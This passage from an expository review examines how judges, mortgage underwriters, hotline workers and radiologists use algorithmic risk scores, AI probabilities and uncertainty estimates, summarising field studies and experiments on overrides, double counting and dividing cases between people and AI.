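Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that neither kind of error changed significantly. The trial had about 945 cases in each group and a misconduct rate near 30%, so it could have missed a difference of up to about four percentage points.

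The same trial found that the PSA's recommendations alone were wrong more often than judges deciding without them, and more often called for needless cash bail. This finding and the apparently conflicting results from the mid-Atlantic city could both be true, because the two studies examined different tools and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed and test only how well the tool ranks people. The Dane County comparison tests the recommendations as issued, including the PSA's threshold for recommending cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well even if that threshold is set in the wrong place.

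### Do overrides follow the tool's uncertainty?

None of these field studies tests whether judges override more often when the tool's estimate is less certain. Angelova and colleagues come closest, asking whether the better judges reserve their overrides for scores near the point where the recommendation changes. They found that they don't. Better and weaker judges had almost identical release rates at every score.

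Those release rates fall steadily as the score rises, so judges override "release" most often just below the cut-off and "detain" most often just above it. But a score near the cut-off isn't necessarily uncertain. It may be based on thousands of similar past defendants and have a very narrow range, while a score far from the cut-off may be based on a combination of facts that is rare in the tool's data. Overrides would also cluster near the cut-off if judges simply had different thresholds and ignored the tool's reliability.

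Researchers could probably use existing records for a proper test of whether judges already sense some of a tool's uncertainty without being shown it. They could refit the tool to resampled data, calculate a range of scores for each past defendant, and check whether overrides were more common where the range was wide or crossed the cut-off.

Similarly, Judge Williams in Esthappan's study found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, and doubted that a score in the middle helped much. This treats a moderate risk as a lack of information. A well-supported estimate of 40% can be very informative to a judge who would otherwise have guessed 70%.

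### Using the score as cover

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges described using risk scores when it suited them, often for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

Judge Brown wanted to know what lay behind a high score before agreeing with it, but relied on the score most when there was no time to read the file. Other judges disregarded scores when they thought the charge mattered more. Esthappan watched Judge Garcia interrupt a defence lawyer to order detention for a defendant with a low risk score, because the case involved a high-capacity magazine.

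Politics also influenced how judges used the scores. Judge Hall admitted sometimes citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice may end up in the newspaper if that person commits a crime, but detaining someone with a low score carries no such risk. We can't determine from interviews how often these motives decide a case, but two sets of court records fit the judges' accounts.

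Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The tool presumably did not become more reliable during the campaign, so its reliability probably does not explain why judges followed it more often.

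Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. After the state introduced it, sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that a low score gave judges some protection if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime. Several judges had suggested this to them.

If judges use scores to support decisions they already favor, a range could make this easier. Given a range of 30% to 50%, a judge could cite 50% to justify detention or 30% to justify release. This is speculation, since the courts in these studies did not show ranges, but it suggests that a court introducing them should also record what each judge would have decided without one.

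### Hotline workers and a faulty score

Workers at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at recognising bad scores, although they had no uncertainty estimate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, and a tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some scores were too high or too low.

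The researchers recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This comparison largely avoids the selective-labels problem, because recalculating a score reveals the error whether or not anyone learns what happened to the child. The comparison can't show that the worker's final decision was right, since even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate.

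The workers had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault affected neither source. A worker who hears an alarming account and then finds several earlier reports has good reason to doubt a low score.

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had information from outside the tool, and most of them made worse decisions than the tool would have. This may be partly because people can catch some kinds of error but not others. Someone who knows the correct facts about a family can notice when a tool has them wrong. But when a tool correctly estimates a defendant's risk of missing court at 14% and the defendant then misses it, a judge could not have predicted that from the file.

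An uncertainty estimate might not have helped the hotline workers, because the software would have calculated it from the same wrong inputs and could easily have reported high confidence in a wrong score.

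## Lending: applications the system refers to a person

A bail judge decides every case, whatever the score, but a lender has far more cases and can use software to choose which ones a person looks at. In the simplest arrangement, the software approves the safest applications, declines the riskiest, and sends the rest to an underwriter, who makes the final decision.

The system refers the middle group to a person for the same reason a judge might order an inquiry. A closer look is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 9 when a borrower defaults, which puts the decision threshold at a 10% risk of default. Suppose also that an underwriter who checks the documents is equally likely to find that the real risk is half the software's estimate or 1.5 times it.

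| Software's estimate | Risk after review | Without review | After review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% or 3% | Approve | Approve either way | 0 |
| 10% | 5% or 15% | No gain either way | Approve at 5%, decline at 15% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 15% or 45% | Decline | Decline either way | 0 |

On these assumptions, a review can change the decision only for estimates between about 7% and 20%. But some applicants have much less on record than others. An applicant with almost nothing on record might have an estimate of 4%, based on a three-in-four chance of being a 1% risk and a one-in-four chance of being a 13% risk. Reviewing that application is worth 0.075 units, yet a lender who goes by the estimate alone would approve it automatically. To refer the right people, the lender needs to know both the estimated risk and how much a review could change that estimate.

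### What a mortgage lender sees

Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its Desktop Underwriter (DU) is the most widely used system for checking US mortgage applications. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists four possible DU results.

| Result | Meaning | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is low enough and the loan meets the rules | The underwriter verifies the information and decides |
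| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is low enough but the loan breaks a rule | The lender may fix the problem and resubmit, or sometimes underwrite by hand |
| Refer with Caution | The risk looks too high | The lender may underwrite by hand in limited circumstances |
| Out of Scope | DU can't assess this product, loan or borrower | The lender must underwrite by hand |

Only the last result is an abstention. It means that DU is "unable to underwrite" the case, according to *Out of Scope Recommendations*, a copy of Fannie Mae's text. "Refer with Caution" is closer to a rejection than to a request for a second opinion. If a serious error in the credit report caused it, the underwriter should have the error corrected and resubmit the application. Fannie Mae allows manual underwriting if there isn't time to correct the error, or if special circumstances explain the applicant's bad credit.

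The lender also gets a report with messages about the application. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) describes these messages and mentions neither a probability of default nor a range. Some messages are warnings about the data, such as a frozen credit report or an unusually large number of resubmissions, which may mean someone is adjusting the numbers until the loan passes. The warnings don't affect DU's recommendation, but they may be more useful to an underwriter than a confidence score, because each one identifies something specific to check.

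The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, mainly for people with small down payments and lower credit scores. It is part of the US housing department, HUD, whose algorithm for these loans gives only two results. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, "Accept" means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, with some exceptions, and "Refer" means an underwriter must assess it. The lender may not approve or deny a loan on the algorithm's assessment alone, so no application is declined automatically, at least under the written rules.

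An underwriter can't tell from the word "Refer" alone whether the applicant is a well-documented bad risk or someone about whom the algorithm has little information. HUD has also used referral for people it considered risky, regardless of how certain the algorithm's assessment was. Its *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013) ordered lenders to treat an application as a "Refer" if the credit score was below 620 and debt payments took more than 43% of income, even if the algorithm had accepted it.

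Abstention also works only if someone can take the case. In 2020, DU was wrongly returning "Out of Scope" for one of Virginia's state-backed mortgage programs. Lenders who get that result are supposed to underwrite the loan manually, but the program did not allow manual underwriting, as Virginia Housing (2021) reminded them. Fannie Mae later changed the software to return "Approve/Ineligible" instead.

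### How often lenders depart from the recommendation

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, analysed nearly nine million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Each had gone through Fannie Mae's DU, a similar system run by its counterpart Freddie Mac, or the FHA's algorithm. The researchers counted every result other than an approval of an eligible loan as a denial by the system. Their percentages work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 applications.

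| System's result | Applications | Lender approved | Lender denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve and eligible | 940 | 874 | 66 |
| Anything else | 60 | 24 | 36 |

Lenders went against the system in about 9% of cases. They denied 7% of the applications it recommended and approved 40% of the others. Because the system recommended so many, it had recommended about two-thirds of the applicants lenders turned down.

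These figures overstate how often underwriters disagreed with the system about risk. An underwriter can also reach a different decision because of new information, such as when an applicant passes the automated check but can't prove their income, or the house is worth less than expected. The 40% is also hard to compare with bail judges' override rates, because a person who approves an application the system referred to them hasn't overridden it. But some of the 60 applications got a result much closer to a no, and the data don't separate them from the rest.

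Many departures from the system's recommendations come from lenders' fixed rules rather than individual judgments. Lenders add these rules, called overlays, to the system's own requirements. *FHA Overlays* (2026), one lender's list, requires two years of tax returns from anyone who works for a family business, whatever the system recommends. The lender set this rule before the applicant applied, so it can't reflect how uncertain the system's assessment of that applicant is.

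Overlays seem to matter a great deal. Bhutta and his co-authors measured how strict each lender was by comparing White applicants with the same system result and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. The strictest third of lenders were about 13 percentage points more likely to deny such an applicant than the most lenient third. An applicant's choice of lender can therefore affect the decision more than an uncertainty estimate plausibly would.

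### Whether the stricter lenders were right

Bhutta and colleagues also had data from 48 lenders on how many government-backed loans fell at least 60 days behind within a year. Stricter lenders had fewer late loans. The relationship weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for borrowers' credit scores, debts and down payments.

This is reasonably good evidence that the extra denials went to riskier applicants. If a lender denied extra applicants at random, the remaining ones would be just as likely to fall behind on payments. Stricter lenders might have attracted safer applicants, but the researchers checked and found only modest differences in the recorded facts and none in the risks that only the automated systems could detect.

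This doesn't mean the denials were right, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same problem arises with detained defendants. Rejecting a group with a 10% risk of default will lower a lender's default rate if its other borrowers are safer, even though nine in ten of the people rejected would have repaid. Whether the rejections are justified depends on the threshold for acceptable risk, and a lender's threshold may not suit the public. Bhutta and his co-authors note that strict overlays may not be entirely justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

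Lenders also went against the system more often for Black applicants (15%) than for White applicants (8%). They denied Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same system result and similar finances, though the most lenient lenders had almost no gap. Part of the overall gap probably reflects facts missing from the data, such as savings.

Lenders often attributed the extra denials of minority applicants to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. The underwriters may have been finding real problems. But in a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If a lender gives some applicants less help with their documents, the person who reviews doubtful cases will get worse information about those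 applicants.

### Applicants with no credit score

The most common abstention in lending happens before a mortgage system receives the application, when a credit-scoring company doesn't give someone a score. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has counted the people without scores. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) gives these figures for December 2020.

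| Adults in the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| With a credit score | 87.5% |
| With a record that shows no recent activity, and no score | 5.9% |
| With a record that holds too little information, and no score | 3.9% |
| With no credit record | 2.7% |

About one adult in eight, or some 32 million people, therefore had no score. The CFPB's widely cited earlier report had estimated that 11% of adults had no record in 2010. The corrected figure is 5.8%, because the data behind the first estimate left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people reclassified as having a record still had no score.

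Scoring companies set their own minimum for how much information a file needs before they will score it. Kambara and Luce used one company's model and call the records "unscored" rather than "unscorable" because another model might score them. A company could immediately reduce the number of unscored people by accepting files with less information, but lenders would then see ordinary-looking scores that were much less certain. Unless those scores came with a range, lenders would lose the warning that a missing score had given them.

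A missing score reflects a lack of evidence, so a lender should treat it differently from a low score. Fannie Mae's rules partly do this. *B3-5.4-01, Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025) lets an underwriter assess someone without a score by using other evidence of how they pay their bills, if the property is a single home that the borrower will live in and the loan meets other conditions. People whose score is below the minimum generally can't use this route. Nor can people with a past bankruptcy or foreclosure until they have rebuilt their credit and have a score again.

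DU can also assess some of these applicants itself. Bhutta and his co-authors report that it considers an applicant's cash flow, but only when none of the borrowers has a credit score. In 2021, Fannie Mae added rent payments to the facts DU considers. Using new kinds of data is sensible when more of the same data can't remove the doubt. For example, a bank statement may show that someone with an empty credit file has paid rent on time for six years.

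Other lenders refuse applicants who have no credit score, even though a missing score means only that the scoring company couldn't assess them. The same *FHA Overlays* that asks for the tax returns requires every borrower to have at least one credit score, so an applicant without one can't get an FHA loan from that lender, whatever an underwriter might have found.

The nine million applications don't show how common this is, because the researchers excluded everyone without a valid score. They did find that applications with no recommendation from an automated system were very likely to be denied, and that minority applicants were more likely to receive no recommendation.

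### Scores that say less about some people

A credit score can be much less informative for one applicant than for another. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, including minority and low-income applicants. The main cause was thin credit files, and a better formula would not have helped much. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in mortgage approval rates.

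An imprecise score can lead to fewer approvals even though its errors go in both directions. For example, suppose a lender has 100 applicants, of whom 50 have a 2% risk of default and 50 have a 10% risk, and it approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 5%. The scoring company sorts them into a "good" half and a "bad" half and reports each half's actual default rate, so the scores are perfectly calibrated.

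| People sorted correctly | Default rate in the "good" half | Low-risk people approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 50 |
| 80% | 3.6% | 40 |
| 60% | 5.2% | 0 |

If the score is noisy enough, the lender rejects all 50 low-risk people, even though the lender and the scoring company both calculate correctly. Sorting high-risk people into the "good" half doesn't offset these rejections, because it raises that half's default rate above the threshold.

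As in the bail example, a range would help only a lender who can investigate before deciding. A review should not change the refusal for an applicant with a well-supported estimate of 5.2%, but it may show that an applicant whose 5.2% is a mixture of 2% and 10% is an excellent borrower. A lender who sees only the score can't tell these applicants apart.

### Experiments with people who judge loans

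The systems don't give underwriters an uncertainty estimate, so the mortgage records can't show what underwriters would do with one. Experiments can add an estimate, but the best-known experiments tested members of the public rather than underwriters.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited people online to predict how likely defendants were to reoffend or miss court, and how likely borrowers were to default. They showed participants an algorithm's estimate, varying how and when it appeared. Some versions improved the predictions, but in every version participants judged their own accuracy and the algorithm's poorly, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

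If people can't work out for themselves when an algorithm is reliable, a stated uncertainty estimate might help. Marusich and colleagues tested this in two online experiments (*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, 2024). Participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for each case made better decisions than those who saw only the AI's prediction, and the benefit held across several ways of displaying the estimate.

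This is encouraging, but the participants, like the court professionals who judged written cases, had only a fixed set of facts. An underwriter can ask for another bank statement, so an uncertainty estimate could help more in a real office than in an online study. It could also make no difference, if the lender's own additional rules ("overlays") forbid the loan.

A lender could test this cheaply by attaching an uncertainty estimate to a random half of the applications its system refers. It could then record whether underwriters ask for more documents when the estimated uncertainty is higher, whether the documents change their minds, and how the approved loans perform. Approval counts alone would not show whether underwriters asked for documents or changed their minds because of them.

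### When the score counts as the decision

EU data protection law treats a lending decision differently depending on whether a person has a real influence on it. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will meet their payment obligations. A woman complained about her score after a lender refused her a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan almost every time an applicant had a low score. The law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with such serious effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. When the decision is based on consent or a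 contract, the person can demand that a human intervene. The court did not say how often a lender must depart from a score for the decision to count as the lender's own.

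## Radiologists shown an AI's probabilities

Unlike most judges and mortgage underwriters, the radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw an AI's actual probabilities, in this case for possible findings on a chest X-ray. These differ slightly from a defendant's risk score because they concern whether an abnormality is already present, rather than what someone might do in the future. A probability near 0% or 100% therefore indicates high confidence that the abnormality is absent or present, and one near 50% means that the AI couldn't classify the image clearly either way.

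### The experiment

The 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to give its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. Radiologists usually also have a clinical history, such as lab results and a note from the treating doctor, which can change what the image means. For example, a cloudy patch is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough. The experiment had four versions of the task: the X-ray alone, with the history, with the AI's probabilities, and with both.

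Reading a patient twice creates problems, and so does reading each patient only once, so the researchers used three designs.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist did | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Read 60 patients once, 15 in each version | No patient read both with and without the AI |
| 2 | 33 | Read 60 patients in all four versions, at least two weeks apart | Might remember a patient |
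| 3 | 35 | Read 50 patients without the AI, then again with it | The AI always comes with a second look |

Memory doesn't seem to have mattered much in the second design. Radiologists moved their assessments toward the AI's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai hospital. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

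### Why the average didn't improve

The AI scored 85% on AUC, the ranking measure that researchers also use for bail tools, and outscored 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining the AI's probability with a radiologist's own would have raised the AUC to 88%.

Seeing the AI's probability reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18.3%, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the panel's answer, which counts as either 0% or 100%. The AI increased that distance by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. The clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, so the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small improvement.

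The average combines gains and losses. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, with a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the probability did better than those who didn't. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, they did worse. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and hurt those who were confident that a finding was absent. This last pattern is weaker evidence of the AI's effect, because extreme first answers tend to move toward the middle on a second reading even without an AI.

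Uncertain predictions would not do this to someone who used them perfectly, so the radiologists must have been getting something wrong.

### A model of how radiologists combine the evidence

The researchers' model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule for updating on new evidence, Bayes' rule, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then gives each part a weight:

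log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds come from their reading of the same patient without the AI. The weight *d* is 1 if they keep that opinion at full strength, and a lower value pulls it toward 50%. The weight *b* is 1 if they give the AI's evidence full strength and 0 if they ignore it. If *b* is smaller than *d*, they show automation neglect.

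A radiologist could use either of two likelihood ratios to weigh the AI's prediction. The correct one measures how much the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. The other measures how much it would add for someone who knew only how common the finding is. A radiologist who uses the second one treats the prediction as independent evidence, even though the radiologist and the AI looked at the same X-ray.

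To find out which ratio radiologists act on, the researchers used 11,420 assessments from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist read the same patient's images with and without the AI. They estimated the correct ratio by training a separate model to predict the panel's answer from the AI's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. The version in which radiologists treat the AI as independent fitted their behaviour much better, so they counted evidence from the image twice. In that version *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, which means they also gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its weight.

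### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray, decides it is probably harmless, and puts the probability of the finding at 5%. The AI puts it at 50%. Someone who knew only the base rate would multiply the odds by 9 to go from 10% to 50%. But the AI's 50% comes largely from the shadow, which the radiologist has already considered. Suppose that, because of this overlap, the AI's prediction should only double the radiologist's odds.

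| What the radiologist does with the AI's 50% | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1 | 5% |
| Allows for the overlap correctly | 2 | 9.5% |
| Treats it as independent, with half weight | 3 | 13.6% |
| Treats it as independent, with full weight | 9 | 32.1% |

If the threshold for follow-up is 12%, the correct decision is no follow-up. The radiologist who gives the AI half weight on the log scale orders follow-up, despite being too sceptical of the AI in one sense. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the estimated probability is 11.7%, which is too high but just below the threshold. Part of that increase is unrelated to the AI, because a *d* of 0.88 alone raises 5% to 7%.

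(A 12% threshold implies that missing a finding is about seven times as bad as a needless follow-up. The median radiologist's decisions in the experiment imply a ratio of about two, and so a threshold near 33%. The same error matters there too. Someone who starts at 18% should end at 31%, but treating the AI as independent with half weight takes them to 40%.)

In this example, it would be a mistake to advise radiologists who underweight the AI to trust it more. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight without allowing for the overlap would move to 32%, and the low weight partly cancels this double counting.

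Giving the AI's prediction less weight doesn't reliably correct for ignoring its overlap with what the radiologist has already seen, because the overlap differs from case to case. Sometimes the prediction should even lower the radiologist's estimate when it would otherwise seem to raise it. If a shadow on the image would normally lead the AI to a probability of 80%, then 50% is mild evidence that the shadow is harmless. A radiologist who treats the 50% as independent of what they saw still raises their estimate, however little weight they give it. Agarwal and colleagues found that ignoring the overlap reversed the direction of the evidence in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI moved radiologists 4.2 points further from the panel's answer. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average, although correct updating would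 have lowered them.

Automation neglect alone wouldn't cause this harm. If radiologists gave their own opinion full weight and the correct likelihood ratio too little, they would adjust their estimates in the right direction, but not far enough. Any decision they changed as a result would be one they should have changed.

The evidence for automation neglect is less solid than the evidence for double counting. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for miscalibration before estimating the weights, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64, leaving almost no sign that radiologists favour their own reading over the AI's. The version with double counting still fitted best.

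Automation neglect does not have to come from a dislike of machines. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues found that clinicians gave more weight to advice about cancer patients when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

Double counting is a problem for anyone designing an uncertainty estimate, because radiologists can't tell from a perfectly calibrated 50%, even with a range around it, how much of the information behind it they already have. One solution would be for radiologists to enter their own probability first and for software to combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that people might change what they report to influence the result.

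### How far the findings hold

One headline result, that the AI is better than most radiologists, depends heavily on which radiologists set the standard. If the standard is the average reading of the other radiologists in the experiment instead of the panel's, the AI beats only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, rather than 78%. However, that standard favours the radiologists, because it counts any mistake they tend to share as correct.

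The lack of an average benefit is more robust. Across five other ways of setting the standard, the AI's effect ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point decline. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found a slightly more favourable result in the same data after converting every probability to a yes or no and including 15 findings. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. The AI's average effect is probably best described as little or no improvement.

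Some radiologists gained more than others, and 48% improved on the two main findings. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. Martin found a more promising predictor in calibration. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. This makes sense, since people need to know how reliable they are to decide when to defer. The result is tentative because it was no longer statistically significant under some other measures of calibration.

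Some evidence suggests that the participants took the task seriously, even though they were reading old X-rays for a study. They disagreed with the panel about 19% of the time on the two main findings, as often as the radiologists who originally diagnosed these patients. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. Reading remotely, as they did in the study, is also a normal part of most participants' work.

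The experiment can't show how radiologists behave after years with the same system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. This AI gives only a yes or a no. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, though some still rejected half. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully, and the override rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

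Follow-up scans don't show whether the overrides were right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI did not flag. In 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan in that time, and they are unlikely to be typical.

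Better training might have prevented the errors. Participants in the X-ray experiment studied 50 examples of the AI's output and had to pass a short test, which included a question on what an 80% probability means. This is more training than many users of such tools get, but it apparently didn't include feedback on their own readings. In the design with four sessions, the AI's effect on accuracy was about the same in every session, so practice alone did not noticeably help.

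Feedback may not be enough either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictional patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or weakly responsive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly responsive" patients and only 56% of the others, and at the end they rated it more effective in the first group. This was partly because they withheld the drug mostly from patients they thought would not benefit, so they tested the label unevenly. Radiologists who look hardest at the cases an AI flags could get similarly lopsided evidence.

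### Giving each case to the AI or to the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't properly combine the AI's probability with their own judgment, hospitals should mostly stop asking them to. They propose using the probability to assign cases, so that the AI decides the ones it is confident about and a radiologist reads the rest, usually without seeing the AI's probability.

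The researchers worked out the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, the share of cases that go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of these the radiologist should work without the AI. Compared with having unaided radiologists read every case, the most accurate arrangement leads to fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

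Even where seeing the AI's probabilities improved the radiologists' answers, the AI alone did better. If radiologists updated correctly on those probabilities, the best arrangement would instead be for the AI to decide the clear cases alone and for radiologists to see its probability in all the others.

Another study of chest X-rays supports splitting the cases. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, physicians and an AI checked the X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition.

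| Who was uncertain | Share of X-rays | Physicians' accuracy | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 20.8% | 69.8% | 59.6% |
| The physicians | 5.6% | 62.6% | 79.4% |

Both were uncertain about only 1.7% of the images. When one of them is unsure, then, the other can usually help.

I see three difficulties with the proposal. The calculation treats one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray can show many. If a radiologist has to look at the image for a possible rib fracture anyway, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little time. The calculation also relies on the panel's standard, and the AI does much worse when measured against other radiologists' readings. Finally, the radiologists in the experiment read an ordinary mix of cases, and they may behave differently if they know they were given a case because the AI's prediction was uncertain. Other researchers have tested this directly.

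### Risk estimates with and without a range

Radiologists in the X-ray experiment saw single probabilities without ranges, which is also what most medical prediction tools give. Riley and colleagues would like the tools to give ranges too, but they note that ranges are hard to communicate to patients and that doctors should not always try. No trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to see the same patient's risk with or without a range. The available studies either leave out the range or show it to everyone.

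Even a plain risk estimate often changes decisions little on average. *Impact of a non-return-to-work prognostic model (WORRK)* describes a randomised trial with real rehabilitation patients. Clinicians assigned patients to a shorter programme only 3 percentage points more often when they knew the patient's predicted risk of not returning to work. The researchers had hoped for 15 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

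*Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients* (Duijzer, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested a calculator for people who have had a blood clot. Blood thinners prevent another clot but can cause bleeding, and the calculator estimates both risks. Clinicians who saw the estimates recommended indefinite treatment in 49% of cases, compared with 56% for those who did not, and chance could explain the difference. When the second group then saw the estimates, they changed 35% of their decisions. For the two patients with the highest bleeding risks (22% and 15% over five years), most of the changes were toward shorter treatment.

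These two results are hard to reconcile. For the patient with a 22% bleeding risk, two thirds of clinicians changed their minds after seeing the estimates, but clinicians who had the estimates from the start decided much like those who had none. Asking someone the same question again with a new number on the screen may suggest that they should change their answer. Studies that compare the same person's answers before and after they see an estimate could therefore exaggerate its influence.

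This is a problem for the one study that comes close to testing a range. *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2023) asked 20 emergency physicians to estimate the chance that patients had bacteria in their blood. Each physician judged 100 past cases, first alone and then after seeing the AI's prediction with a 95% range. The researchers classed a prediction as uncertain when its range included 5%, their decision threshold.

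| Cases | AUC of the AI alone | Physicians before | Physicians after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 77% | 64% | 70% |
| 585 with a range that excluded 5% | 79% | 65% | 71% |
| 415 with a range that included 5% | 62% | 57% | 59% |

The physicians improved overall, unlike the radiologists, and nearly all the improvement came from cases where the AI was more certain. Because every physician saw the range, we can't tell whether they paid attention to it. The AI was also much less accurate in the uncertain cases, so it could help them less there, and physicians who looked only at the single probability could have produced the same pattern.

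The physicians said the ranges made the model more trustworthy, rating this 4.1 out of 5 on average. But a useful range should make people trust some predictions more and others less, and a general rise in trust could lead them to follow bad predictions too.

Skin cancer specialists were only slightly more confident in their diagnoses when an AI was confident than when it was uncertain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians who could see the AI's confidence rated their own at 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. Before they could see it, the ratings were 7.54 and 7.47. The display widened the gap by only 0.06 points, while the clinicians' confidence rose in both kinds of case. It also added explanations of the AI's diagnosis, which may account for some of that rise.

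A proper trial of uncertainty ranges would give clinicians the same probability with either a narrow range or a wide one, and let them order another test. The ranges would also need to be worth using. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports on 59,400 models for diagnosing ovarian cancer that differed in amount of data, modelling choices, population and measurement methods. With more data, the estimates for individual patients varied less, but the other differences still caused large disagreements, so a range that reflects only the amount of data can be far too narrow.

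## Clinicians told that the AI defers to them

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by simulation. They separately collect a doctor's and an AI's answers to the same cases, then choose the cases on which the AI should abstain. They score the doctor's answers on those cases and the AI's answers on the rest. The proposals for dividing X-rays between radiologists and an AI are based on calculations like this.

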